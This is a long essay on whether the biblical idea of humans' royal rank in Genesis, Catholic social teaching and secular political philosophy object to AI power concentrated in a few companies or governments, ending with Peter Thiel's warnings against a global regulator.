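Jehoiachin was a king of Judah whom the Babylonians took into exile. According to the last verses of 2 Kings, a new king of Babylon released him from prison after thirty-seven years, gave him a seat above the other captive kings and let him eat at the royal table for the rest of his life. Clay tablets from Babylon record oil rations for him, still under the title king of Judah. He had a title, a rank and an income, but he ruled nothing. If Genesis 1 dates from the exile or soon after, its first readers probably knew of him.

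The distinction between rank and office matters because many Christians believe that nobody can lose the rank. In The Gospel Coalition's *How AI Makes Us Sovereign Slaves*, Chris Watkin argues from Psalm 8 that God has crowned human beings and that no machine can take the crown away. This is a comfort to anyone who fears that AI will make people worthless. It also suggests that the few who control AI could never take the rank from everyone else. There is still a case against their control, because Genesis also commissions people to rule, and others can take that work away from them.

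The argument starts from the premise that God gave every human being a share in ruling the earth. Having a share means having some real part in the work and in decisions about it, and an income is no substitute. If a few people control the AI systems that do most of the work and make most of the decisions, everyone else loses that part. So nobody may set up such an arrangement, even with good intentions.

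The owners of AI would be in the position of the Babylonian gods, but with machines instead of humans to do their work. Most people would be worse placed than the humans in the Babylonian stories, because the gods needed humans and the owners of sufficiently capable AI would not. In *Atrahasis* the gods go hungry during the flood because they have drowned the people who fed them, and when a survivor finally makes an offering, they gather round it like flies.

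In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis, the English literary scholar and Christian writer, argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is power that some people hold over others, "with Nature as its instrument". His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Those who make or sell such things can withhold them, and paying to use them doesn't make the power one's own, just as paying someone to carry you doesn't make you strong. Lewis also argued that each generation has power over the next, and that if one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, all later people would be weaker, however good their machines.

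For the objection from Genesis, this means that sharing rule over nature requires some attention to who owns the tools. Lewis did not rest his case on Christian doctrine, so people who reject the royal reading can accept it. But he probably overstated it. A printing press or a mobile phone gives its maker some power over buyers, but it also gives buyers considerable power of their own. How much power the maker keeps depends on whether buyers can get the product elsewhere and whether it keeps working without the maker's consent. Lewis also did not think public ownership would solve the problem, since the power would then belong to a government.

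The second step of the argument is the hardest to defend, because Genesis does not specify how large each person's part must be. Most people in history have been peasants, servants or slaves with little say over the land they worked. Either they were deprived of their office long before AI, or a very small part is enough. An objector can accept that they were deprived and add that even a serf decided how to hold the plough, whereas AI could make the loss complete and permanent.

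God gives the commission to the first humans in the plural, so he may have meant it for each person or for the human race as a whole. Barlow quotes the Dutch theologian Herman Bavinck, who held that only humanity in its entirety is the finished image of God. If the race holds the office together, a few could perhaps exercise it for everyone. Accountants don't fail in their calling because other people grow their food. But accountants have some other part in the common work, whereas in the extreme case most people would have none. Bavinck's view therefore allows a lot of specialization, but it doesn't obviously allow a few to do all the ruling. The objection to AI in few hands also assumes that equal rule over animals and the earth has some bearing on rule over people, which is a separate dispute.

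### A lawful market leader

The objection from Genesis would have little force against a company that came to supply most of the world's AI because its models were the best, as long as it obeyed the law, its customers could leave, and courts and regulators could overrule it. A shopkeeper who uses the company's AI to write software she could never have afforded has more control over her part of the world than before. She passes DeBenedictis's test, and so does the company in its dealings with her.

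*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without theology. Concentration alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow, and spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe. The results depend on whether the powerful are accountable, whether others can contest their decisions, and how authority is distributed in practice.

DeBenedictis would still object if businesses replaced their workers with AI and the owners kept the gains. That may well be unjust, but losing a wage is different from losing a share in ruling. A warehouse worker who spent the day following instructions from a headset may have had very little share in ruling to lose. The argument from shared rank is stronger for a farmer or a nurse whose job involved judgment, if no other work of that kind is available.

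The case changes when customers can no longer leave. If a farmer cannot water the fields, get a loan or sell the harvest without a system that the company can switch off, the farmer rules the farm only with the company's permission. This is true even if the company is polite and has never cut anyone off. A duty to serve everyone, a right of appeal to someone outside the company, or a competitor worth switching to would each largely answer the objection, and none of these requires the company to be small. The declaration that Walter Kim endorsed rejects AI monopolies in general, which goes slightly further than shared royal rank supports.

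### A developer that sets the values of a billion people's adviser

An Egyptian statue of the god Horus, now in a museum in Chicago, has a hole bored through it from the tail to the beak. According to Barlow, a priest hid in a room underneath, pulled cords to make the head seem to nod, and answered worshippers' questions through the hole. Barlow adds that no priests speak through chatbots, but private companies choose the writing the systems learn from and then train them to be helpful and encouraging. Chatbot users, like the worshippers, get an answer without seeing the people who shaped it.

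A billion users is realistic, since Gong reported in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The developer of such a system cannot force its users to do anything, but it influences how they judge what is true, fair or worth doing. Barlow connects this kind of judgment with the image of God. He writes that people need wisdom to tell good from evil in order to rule, the same wisdom Solomon asked for when he became king. Barlow does not use this to criticize developers, but others could argue that if judging is part of ruling, a developer that settles moral questions for a billion people has taken over some of the work God gave them.

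The users may not notice, because AI can make them feel powerful. Watkin remarks that it offers everyone the status of a monarch, with agents bowing and awaiting commands, while people gradually lose the ability to do things for themselves. He is concerned with users' habits and desires, and does not discuss who should control the systems. But many kings gave orders all day while depending on a minister for everything they knew. A chatbot's users are in a similar position, except that a company decides how their adviser behaves.

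Parents, teachers, preachers and Bible translators all shape other people's values, so the objection cannot be to that alone. Developers cannot avoid it either, since users learn something about morality even from a system that declines to give moral opinions. But a bad preacher reaches only one congregation, whose members can discuss what they heard. One group of developers can now shape the values of a large part of humanity in private conversations, and can change the content overnight without telling anyone.

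Gong said in Rome that profit-driven technology companies should not determine society's moral compass for AI. As a remedy, he proposed an independent evaluation, run with universities and many religious groups, of whether AI systems describe faiths and believers accurately and respectfully. Religious leaders have their own reasons to want this. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) reports that Tyler Deaton, whose foundation sponsored the meeting, called AI the greatest current threat to religious freedom. Published scores might well improve the systems, but developers would still make every decision, much as a king still rules after his subjects petition him.

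Shared rank seems to require more than that. It would be a reason to let users change the values of the system they use, keep several different systems in wide use, and give the public some say in the values a system starts with. Uriah Kim would add schools in which students practise judgment instead of outsourcing it. A company could still build a popular adviser. The objection is fairly strong in this case. It supports a demand for a share in the decisions, but doesn't establish how large that share should be.

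### A head of government with loyal machines

The objection would apply in full to an elected president who replaced soldiers, police and senior officials with AI systems that obey only the president. Even Assyrian kings depended on guards and scribes, but this president would not. Saul's guards had no vote and no rights against the king, but they could refuse an order, and their refusal gave them a small part in governing Israel. People have kept some of this power even under the worst rulers. The president would take it away as soon as the AI systems replaced them, even before giving a bad order.

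This does not mean that every office must keep its human staff. Software that calculates taxes under a published law, with courts able to check it, has no special loyalty to the president. Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards that would preserve some possibility of refusal without keeping people in every job. Governments would set rules for their own use of advanced AI and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. AI companies would inspect their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with more than one group. The inspections would also protect the president, because the systems might secretly obey the company that built them.

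Human refusal is an imperfect safeguard. Doeg did what he was told, and soldiers have disobeyed elected governments and overthrown them. It matters to the objection that rulers still depend on many people who can each refuse, including some who will refuse for bad reasons.

Hardly anyone needs Genesis as a reason to condemn a president who does this to stay in power forever. The royal reading matters more if the president is kind and the voters approve. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes voting as how people keep a government's goals in line with their own, and voters might choose to give it up in exchange for safety or wealth. It would then be hard to object on grounds of consent. Someone who believes that God gave each person a share in ruling can still object that nobody is entitled to give that share up. The Bible only partly supports this objection. When the Israelites demanded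 a king, God told Samuel to warn them what a king would do to them, and then to give them one.

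## Objections to concentrated AI that do not need the royal reading

Pope Leo XIV also objects to AI in few hands, and his case does not depend on the royal reading of Genesis. He sets it out at length in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity", 2026), an encyclical, which is a formal letter of papal teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). *Rerum Novarum* addressed the condition of factory workers and began modern Catholic teaching on economic life.

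Leo XIII complained that a few very rich men had laid on the labouring poor a yoke little better than slavery. But he thought that capital could not do without labour, and this gave workers something to bargain with if they formed associations. A pope writing about AI needs principles that still hold when capital no longer needs their work.

### A relational image and a private power

Leo XIV worries about who owns the technology as well as what it does. In paragraph 5 he writes that the state used to guide innovation, but the main drivers are now private companies, often transnational, with more resources than many governments. He wants regulation but does not think it is enough. Following his predecessor Francis, he asks who holds this power and how they use it. In paragraphs 95 and 96 he objects that the power is opaque as well as private.

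Leo gives his account of human dignity in paragraph 50, under the heading "The human person: image of the Triune God". Christians believe that the one God is three persons, Father, Son and Holy Spirit, bound together in love. Leo therefore understands the image of God in terms of relationship, and this affects what he finds wrong with concentrated power. He begins with the Tower of Babel, which he describes as "a single language, a single technology, a single direction". Middleton blames the single language on an empire that imposed it, but in Leo's version "the people" choose the project together, out of pride and fear, and end up unable to understand one another. He warns humanity as a whole, and a reader could accept the warning without thinking that anyone at Babel had oppressed anyone else.

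None of the encyclical's headings mentions kings. The title of the third chapter pairs technology with "dominance", which Leo treats as a danger rather than a human calling. The nearest thing to a royal theme is the closing Magnificat, Mary's song in Luke's Gospel, in which God brings down the powerful from their thrones and lifts up the lowly. That would suit an attack on overly powerful companies, but it differs from the idea in Genesis 1, where God raises everyone without bringing anyone down.

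Leo XIV contrasts Babel with the story of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court who went to Jerusalem after the exile to rebuild its walls. Nehemiah "did not impose solutions from above", Leo writes, but gave each family a section of wall, listened to their worries and coordinated the work. The builders included goldsmiths, perfumers and one man's daughters, though some nobles refused to help (Nehemiah 3). The story is a much more useful picture of shared responsibility than Babel because it shows what people should do. But Nehemiah had first asked the king of Persia for permission. The families had a real part in the work and some say in how to do it, while the king kept final authority, and a company could organize its users in much the same way.

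### Algorithms and data as goods for everyone

The universal destination of goods is the Catholic principle that God gave the earth's goods to all, so private ownership must serve everyone. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas concluded from it that a starving man who takes bread from someone with more than enough is not stealing. For a long time the principle mainly concerned food and land. In 1991 John Paul II observed that know-how and technology had become a kind of property no less important than land. Leo XIV extends the principle to algorithms and data in paragraphs 65 to 67.

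In some ways the principle suits software better than land. A farmer who lends out a field cannot plant it that year, but a company that lets others copy its model can still use it. Refusing to share is harder to justify when the owner loses so little by sharing. Computer chips are more like fields, since two people cannot use the same chip for different jobs at the same moment.

A company might object that even if God gave the earth to everyone, engineers built its model at enormous cost, and investors would not have paid for it if they had expected to give it away. This is a good argument against a duty to publish everything, but the principle does not impose one. Catholic teaching has always allowed private property, which Leo XIII defended against the socialists of his day, but it asks owners to use their property for other people's good as well as their own. The company also did not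 make its model alone, because the model learned from the writing of millions of people, most of whom the company neither asked nor paid.

A monopolist could satisfy the principle, which is a weakness for anyone worried about power. If one company gave excellent AI to every person on earth for free, the good would have reached everyone, but the company would still decide what the AI did and when to withdraw it. The people receiving it would be in the same position as Jehoiachin, the captive king who was given a ration of oil.

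### Subsidiarity when the higher body is a company

Subsidiarity goes further because it concerns who acts, and not only who benefits. It holds that higher bodies should not take over what people and smaller bodies can do themselves. Pius XI gave the principle its classic form in a 1931 encyclical, when Mussolini was absorbing Italy's independent associations into the state, and people have since used it mostly against governments. But in the same letter Pius complained that a few men who managed other people's money had gained despotic power over the economy. He wrote that they controlled credit and that nobody dared oppose them. His complaint would apply, with little change, to a few people who controlled computing power.

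Leo XIV combines these two complaints. In paragraphs 68 to 72 he treats technology firms as the highest level, which must leave room for those below. A company that wants to replace a town's teachers with its own tutoring system would then be justified only if the town could not do the job, the same condition that applies to a ministry of education. The word "subsidiarity" comes from the Latin for help, and popes have always understood it as a duty to assist smaller bodies as well as to leave them alone. A company might meet that duty by selling the town tools that its teachers could adapt and run themselves.

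Whether one body is "above" another depends on what it can do to the other, not on its legal form. A ministry can compel a school, but a school can refuse a company's offer, which is a fair reason to doubt that a company with serious competitors is above the school. The argument is much weaker for a company whose services people cannot refuse, and Leo seems to have such companies in mind when he writes about firms with greater resources than governments.

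Makers of AI often respond to worries about their influence by promising to make their systems more ethical. In paragraph 107 Leo XIV answers that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality. This objection applies to a developer whose AI advises a billion people, apparently however good the developer's values are. By the same reasoning, a chatbot whose advice fully agreed with Catholic teaching would still be objectionable if a few engineers had decided its morality in private. That is a striking position for a pope, since bishops are also few and also teach morality to about a billion people. Catholics would answer that the bishops hand on a morality they did not invent and cannot change at will, whereas developers have no such restraint.

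In paragraph 110 Leo denies that technical power confers any right to govern. This is close to the royal reading but does not use it. An Assyrian king claimed authority because he stood nearer to a god than other people did. Nobody who runs an AI company claims that. If someone who runs one ever claimed a right to rule, they would more likely base it on understanding the technology better than the rest of us, or on having built something that governs better than politicians do. Paragraph 110 is more useful than the royal reading to someone arguing about AI now, because it contradicts this claim rather than the Assyrian king's.

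### Two speeches in August, and some doubts

Pope Leo XIV took this case to lawmakers and administrators on 21 August 2026, when he received the International Catholic Legislators Network, whose theme for the year ended with the word "control". *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network* (Leo XIV, 2026) calls this theme part of one of the defining questions of the age. *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he told them algorithms were creating a new form of domination and warned of "economic colonialism". *Pope Leo XIV Warns Lawmakers about the Danger of AI to Families* (Dedinsky, 2026) reports that he referred to the encyclical when he said that reliance on AI could widen the economic gap between countries. This adds to the argument, because a country's parliament may be thoroughly democratic and still have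 no influence over a company on another continent.

In *AI must serve common good, not dominate humanity, pope tells lawmakers*, Arocho Esteves (2026) reports that the pope called on the legislators to establish oversight of AI. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers guidance to Catholic lawmakers as they address AI* quotes his wish for "political authority guided by conscience". The same network had met the year before to discuss "Corporate Dominions", according to Vatican News' *Pope* (2025). The legislators chose that phrase themselves, and it applies "dominion", the old word for humanity's rule over the animals, to the rule of companies over people.

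A week later Pope Leo spoke to the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, a body that studies how governments work and counts the Holy See as a member. According to the Holy See Press Office (2026), he opened by recalling that Pius XII had wanted the institute to appeal constantly to the conscience of political authorities. MercoPress' *The Pope says states struggle to control the concentration of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Leo said states had difficulty overseeing AI because a few large economic and technological players held so much of it. Catholic Connect's *Pope Leo* (2026) quotes him as saying that the good of the human family must not be "sacrificed to private interests".

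But the pope also criticized governments. Hale (2026) reports in *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments* that he counted entrusting decisions about human life to machines among today's serious problems. This problem is separate from concentration, since the pope would still object if a hospital or an army handed over such decisions to a machine it had built itself, in a country with a hundred AI companies.

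One criticism of these principles is that they are too general to decide anything. Two Catholic legislators could both accept subsidiarity and still disagree about whether to break up a company, tax it or leave it alone. Popes have usually accepted such disagreement, because they regard these choices as the business of lawmakers who know the circumstances. But a legislator who accepts the principles cannot hold that a company may do as it likes with its AI because it owns it, or that free access for everybody settles the matter.

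A more personal criticism is that it is odd for Pope Leo, one of the last absolute monarchs, to recommend shared responsibility. The pope holds full legislative, executive and judicial power in Vatican City, and ordinary Catholics have no vote on who becomes pope or bishop. This does not make the principle false, and Leo seems aware of the problem, since he ends his chapter on the principles with an "examen", an examination of conscience, for the Church itself. But it does affect what he can mean by participation, because people in the Church can have equal dignity and a great deal of useful work without having an equal say.

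### Pettit on the master who does no harm

The pope describes what algorithms are creating as domination, a term the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines precisely in *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit writes that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. The definition doesn't require actual interference, so a master who never gives his slave an order still dominates him.

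Pettit's later example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes, though he forbids her to eat macaroons. The law of the time let him forbid whatever else he pleased. Pettit says Nora is not free in any matter where Torvald could overrule her, because she acts only with his permission. People who define freedom as the absence of interference have to call her nearly free. Stead and Hobbs, who think power does harm only when its holder uses it against others, would also disagree with Pettit.

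Pettit calls interference arbitrary when the people who suffer it do not control it, and in his later books he calls such interference "uncontrolled". A tax therefore need not dominate anyone if taxpayers can challenge it in court and vote out the government that imposed it. Likewise, an AI company cannot treat every regulation as an attack on its freedom, though it could fairly object to a regulator who answered to nobody.

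Pettit also offers a rough test, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. A woman whose whole business runs on one company's model, and who hesitates to criticize that company in public, fails this test even if the company has never punished a critic. Pettit can therefore explain what is wrong with her situation without mentioning God.

The philosopher Matthew Kramer replied to Pettit with a story about a gentle giant who is strong enough to enslave a nearby village but hates the idea and keeps to himself in the hills. Kramer thinks it absurd to call the villagers unfree, since the giant will almost certainly never bother them. Pettit answers that they still depend on his goodwill. The story seems to me a hard case for Pettit as long as the giant stays in the hills, but it is less of a problem for his view of AI companies. The giant's character is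 fixed for life, while a company can change owners, and it makes its money by being involved in what people do every day.

Pettit's complaint also appears in Nehemiah, the biblical book that Leo chose as his model. The Persians were fairly mild masters, who let the Jews rebuild their temple and city walls. Yet in Nehemiah 9 the people lament that they are slaves in their own land, because foreign kings rule over their bodies and their cattle "at their pleasure". They object to the Persians having this power, without accusing them of using it cruelly.

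### Habermas and the translation of the image

Pettit's argument does not depend on Genesis, but the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that some secular ideas came from religion and still drew on it. In a 2004 debate in Munich with Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, he said that philosophy had translated the belief that humans are made in God's image into the equal dignity of all human beings. He called this a rescuing translation because it makes the content of a religious idea available to people who do not share the religion.

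Habermas held that citizens may argue from their faith in public, but that parliaments and courts must justify laws in terms that everyone can accept. Religious arguments therefore have to be translated into secular language, and he thought secular citizens should help, since believers may have noticed something that others have missed. A legislator persuaded by the objection from Genesis would have to find a secular version before writing it into a law on AI, and the most readily available one is that everyone has equal dignity.

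The objection from equal dignity is also rather thin. Equal dignity forbids companies to humiliate, deceive or discard people, but it is not clear that it forbids a few people to run everything if they treat everyone else well. Habermas himself thought that translating religious ideas into secular language could lose something. In his 2001 speech *Faith and Knowledge*, he said this had happened when sin became mere guilt.

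In that speech Habermas drew more than dignity from the image of God. He was discussing parents who might one day choose their children's genes. In the biblical picture, he argued, God can make human beings without taking away their freedom, because God is not one of them. But a human being who designed another would be deciding the nature of an equal, and the two could never again stand on the same footing. He thought people could follow this argument without believing in a creator.

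Much the same worry applies, though less strongly than it may seem, to the developer of a widely used AI adviser, whose relation to its users would be a little like a maker's to what he has made. Habermas distinguished genes from upbringing because a child can argue with her parents and later reject what they taught her, but cannot argue with her genes. An AI adviser is more like a parent, as long as its users also hear other views. It would be closer to genes for children who had learned to reason from the system whose values they were supposed to judge.

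The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends the idea of a high rank for everyone in a form that does not depend on Genesis. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012) he points out that "dignity" used to mean the standing of a nobleman or a bishop, which commoners did not have. He argues that modern societies did not abolish this rank but extended it to everybody, so that we live in something like an aristocracy with only one class. This has the same structure as the democratization that scholars find in Genesis. Waldron's account also has support in the law, where ordinary people now have protections and a right to a hearing that once belonged to people of high rank.

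### What a share in ruling would add

The royal reading might still contribute a claim to share in ruling. The universal destination of goods entitles people to a benefit, and equal dignity entitles them to protection, but a king also expects to make decisions.

Others have made this claim without the royal reading. Pettit thinks that citizens are free only if they share equally in controlling their government. Habermas held that people are free under a law only if they can regard themselves as its authors. The *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (2004), the Vatican's official summary, calls participation the characteristic implication of subsidiarity and a duty for everyone. So if the royal reading is only a demand for participation, it adds nothing to what Catholics already had.

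The difference appears when the smaller body no longer does the job well. Subsidiarity protects what people *can* do for themselves. When the tutoring company first arrives in a town that runs its own school, the teachers are competent and the company has no excuse for pushing them aside. If, ten years later, children in towns that use the company's system read two years ahead of the others, the town can still run a school, but many parents would say that it can no longer run an adequate one, because the standard has risen. Every improvement in AI raises it again. Because subsidiarity depends on ability, it gives less protection as AI improves, and people worried about concentration would need that protection most when AI does nearly everything better.

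A royal office does not pass to whoever is most able. Kings have often had ministers cleverer than they were, and nobody thought this made the minister king. In Genesis, Pharaoh puts Joseph in charge of Egypt because he can find nobody so wise, but he keeps the throne (Genesis 41:39-40). Applied to the town, this would mean that the parents may hand the teaching over to the company but must be able to take it back, and that the company's better results do not give it the right to decide what the school is for. The children have the same rank as their parents, so the parents could not keep a bad school just to feel in charge.

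If technical power confers no right to govern, as paragraph 110 of the encyclical says, the company cannot take over the school on the ground that its system is better. But this rules out only the company's claim, and someone could accept it and still conclude that the ministry should decide. The claim that God has given each person an office gives a reason why the decision belongs at least partly to the people in the town. I think this reason is the most that the royal reading adds to Leo XIV's argument, and that it is a worthwhile addition.

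The claim to a share in control may not depend on reading the image of God as royal. John Paul II reached a similar conclusion using only the commission to rule. In *Laborem Exercens*, his 1981 encyclical on work, he wrote that human beings are God's image partly through the command to subdue the earth, and that every one of them reflects the creator's action in carrying it out. Later in the letter he argued that each worker should be able to feel like a part-owner of the great workbench at which everyone works. He argued for this share in control without discussing Assyrian or Babylonian royal titles. His argument is harder to use against AI companies, however, because he based the share on a person's work, and people whom AI had put out of work would lose their ground for claiming it. They would keep that ground if the share came from an office that every human holds by being human.

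The relational reading has the advantage of covering people who cannot rule anything. A newborn baby or someone with advanced dementia can love and receive love, or at least God can love them. If the image is an office, one might wonder whether they hold it. Defenders of the royal reading can answer that a king who cannot govern is still king. Joash, for example, became king of Judah at seven, and a priest guided him (2 Kings 11-12).

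The danger in this answer is that a child king needs a regent, and people who control very capable AI could offer themselves as regents for the human race. Everyone would still be called royal, but someone wiser would rule. The royal reading does not exclude this by itself, but it gives people reason to ask the regents when they will hand back control, because a regency is supposed to end when the king is ready. Regents who could never imagine doing so would look much like kings themselves. Pettit's theory deals with the problem more directly, because a regent whom people do not control dominates them from the first day, whatever he promises about when his rule will end.

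A claim to share in ruling may also count against AI that everyone controls. Suppose a country owned its AI in common and every citizen had an equal vote on its goals, but the system did all the work and made all the everyday decisions. No small group would be in charge, and Pettit would find little domination. Yet people who think God made them to govern the earth might feel that, apart from occasional votes, they had stopped doing so. If that complaint is fair, part of what the royal reading adds is an objection to human idleness, which would apply however widely people shared control of AI.

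The royal reading does have a clear advantage in whom it can persuade. Papal teaching on subsidiarity gives an evangelical pastor or an Orthodox rabbi no reason to accept it, and the rabbi doesn't believe in the Trinity, on which Leo's account of the image depends. But both regard Genesis 1 as scripture, so Walter Kim could appeal to it in a newspaper and expect Jews, Catholics and Protestants to follow him. He might lose them if they asked whether the chapter's first readers would have understood any of it to be about kings.

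## The case for strong authority over AI, and the fear of a global regulator

Christians who want strong government have usually started from Romans 13, where Paul tells the Christians of Rome to obey the governing authorities because all authority comes from God. He calls the ruler God's servant, who carries a sword to punish wrongdoers. The emperor at the time was Nero, so Paul evidently did not think a ruler had to be good, or elected, to deserve obedience. If AI lets a handful of people do enormous harm, someone who agrees with Paul may well want a single authority strong enough to stop them.

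### The sword and the image

Many readers trace that sword to Genesis 9:6, where God forbids murder because he made humans in his image, and adds that the killer's blood shall be shed "by man". Martin Luther took this as the founding of civil government, when God began to share with human beings the power of life and death he had kept to himself. The rabbis likewise counted setting up courts among the seven commandments that bind all of Noah's descendants.

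The objection from Genesis can also be used to argue for strong authority over AI. If every human being has royal rank, every murder is a kind of regicide, and somebody needs enough power to prevent it. An AI system that could help a murderer design a plague would threaten millions of lives, which is a reason to keep it under guard.

The verse is less clear than Luther thought. The Hebrew can also mean that the killer will die "for that man", in which case God does not name an executioner, and some scholars read the line as a proverb about what happens to killers. Even on Luther's reading, God gives the authority to "man" without choosing a king, so a jury could hold it as well as an emperor.

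Romans 13 is also about governments, and an AI company cannot claim the authority it describes unless a state delegates some. The British theologian Oliver O'Donovan argues in *The Ways of Judgment* (2005) that secular government's authority lies in judging between right and wrong. That argument supports a regulator that tests a model and forbids its release much better than it supports a state that builds all the AI and uses it to run the economy. The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver (2025), in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, adds that Paul expected Jesus to return very soon, so he supported rulers only for the short term. Anyone who wants a permanent authority over AI therefore needs another argument for making it permanent.

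### Why fewer developers might be safer

The practical argument begins with the number of developers. If each developer of very capable AI had an independent 1% chance per year of releasing something catastrophic, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 3% with three developers and about 63% with a hundred. Competition may increase the risk further. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could gain speed by neglecting safety, and found that adding teams tended to increase the danger.

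A small group can also agree to slow down. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed him. Three people could settle the details informally, whereas a hundred companies in twenty countries would need a treaty. However, competition lawyers normally worry, with good reason, about informal agreements between competitors.

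In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if someone invented a technology that let any small group destroy a city, civilization would need far more intrusive policing and much stronger global governance. He also thought those powers were dangerous in themselves.

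The calculation leaves out the size of each failure. If three companies supply everyone, a hidden fault or a secret loyalty in one company's systems could affect a third of the world. The 1% should also fall if someone competent is watching. Having a few developers whom nobody watches might be the most dangerous arrangement of all, so the case for having few depends on the overseer.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals from members of the US Congress that would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies,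 make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow.

The sponsors of the outline for bipartisan AI safety legislation base their case on accountability and do not mention theology. "No industry gets to police itself," says Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Celeste Maloy, a Republican, wants companies to show that they have done the necessary work and outsiders to check it. A letter to the Senate, published in September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), calls for government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards. Its signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies.

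None of these people asks for fewer developers, but strict regulation may leave fewer anyway, because safety rules cost money to follow and large companies can afford them more easily. The remaining companies may then influence the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticizes a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. A regulator that oversees only three companies can get to know them well, but it may also depend on them for most of its information.

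### Joseph's granaries

Genesis has a story about giving one official control of something everyone needs. Pharaoh dreams of seven fat cows and seven thin ones, and Joseph, a Hebrew prisoner, explains that the dream means seven years of plenty followed by seven years of famine. He advises Pharaoh to collect a fifth of the harvest during the good years. Pharaoh puts him in charge, and Joseph stores grain in the cities (Genesis 41).

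When the famine comes, the plan works. Joseph sells grain to the Egyptians until they have no money left, then trades it for their livestock. The next year they ask him to "buy us and our land in exchange for food" (47:19). Joseph buys all the farmland for Pharaoh, gives the people seed and lets them keep four-fifths of each harvest. They thank him for saving their lives and agree to be Pharaoh's slaves. In the Hebrew text Joseph also moves them into the cities, but in the ancient Greek and Samaritan versions he enslaves them instead.

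Interpreters disagree about whether Joseph did well. Nahmanides, a rabbi in thirteenth-century Spain, admired Joseph's honesty in handing all the money to Pharaoh when he could have hidden some for himself. He also thought the terms generous, since a landowner could have demanded most of the crop. Gordon Wenham, in his 1994 commentary, warns modern readers against thinking of American plantations, and compares ancient slavery at its best to a secure job. These are reasonable points, and the Egyptians in the story do not complain.

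Leon Kass is much harsher in *The Beginning of Wisdom* (2003). He thinks Joseph gave Pharaoh despotic power by reducing a whole people to servitude, and so helped to build the state that later enslaved his own descendants. The Old Testament scholar Walter Brueggemann also blames Joseph for managing a monopoly on behalf of a ruler who feared running out of food. Joseph's good character protected nobody after he died. In the first chapter of Exodus, a new king who "did not know Joseph" puts the Israelites to forced labour.

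The storytellers do not say whether Joseph was right, but the story contains two policies that people arguing about AI often treat as one. The first was to fill the granaries, which saved lives and probably needed a central authority, since few farmers would give up a fifth of a good harvest because of Pharaoh's dream. The second was to sell the grain back for everything the people owned. The famine did not require that price, and Joseph fed his own family without charging them (47:12).

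A detail about the Egyptian priests supports this distinction. They kept their land throughout the famine because Pharaoh gave them a fixed allowance of food (47:22). They depended on the same granaries as everyone else, but they had a right to food from them. Likewise, people might remain free under a government that kept one very dangerous and very useful AI system under guard, if they had a right to the system's benefits and the government could not demand more from them each year.

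The order of events is also a warning, because the Egyptians gave things up one at a time and proposed the last step themselves. The famine lasted seven years, but the narrator says Pharaoh's fifth was still the law in his day (47:26). If people accept emergency control of AI, they need a way to end it that does not depend on the kindness of whoever is in charge.

### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel thinks the overseer is the greater danger. He is an American investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for governments. Since 2025 he has lectured on the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ who in Christian tradition will rule the world shortly before its end. *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern*, a post on The Nerd Reich, a blog hostile to him, quotes an Austrian magazine's account of a confidential session in Innsbruck, for which Thiel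 brought four four-hour lectures to read to about twenty theologians. He gave a sold-out series in San Francisco in autumn 2025 and took it to Paris, Rome and Nashville in 2026.

He and Sam Wolfe set out the argument in *Voyages to the End of the World*, a November 2025 essay in First Things. Since the atomic bomb, they write, science has been able to end the world, and frightened people have looked for a government strong enough to prevent that. They cite a 1946 propaganda film, *One World or None?*, which demanded worldwide control of atomic energy. People have since come to fear AI, climate change and bioweapons as well. But a government with enough power to prevent every catastrophe, they argue, would be a tyranny that nobody could escape, and Paul had warned that people would be saying "Peace and safety" just before destruction came (1 Thessalonians 5:3). They therefore see the choice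 as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and think a Christian should answer "Neither" and hope for new technologies and a third way.

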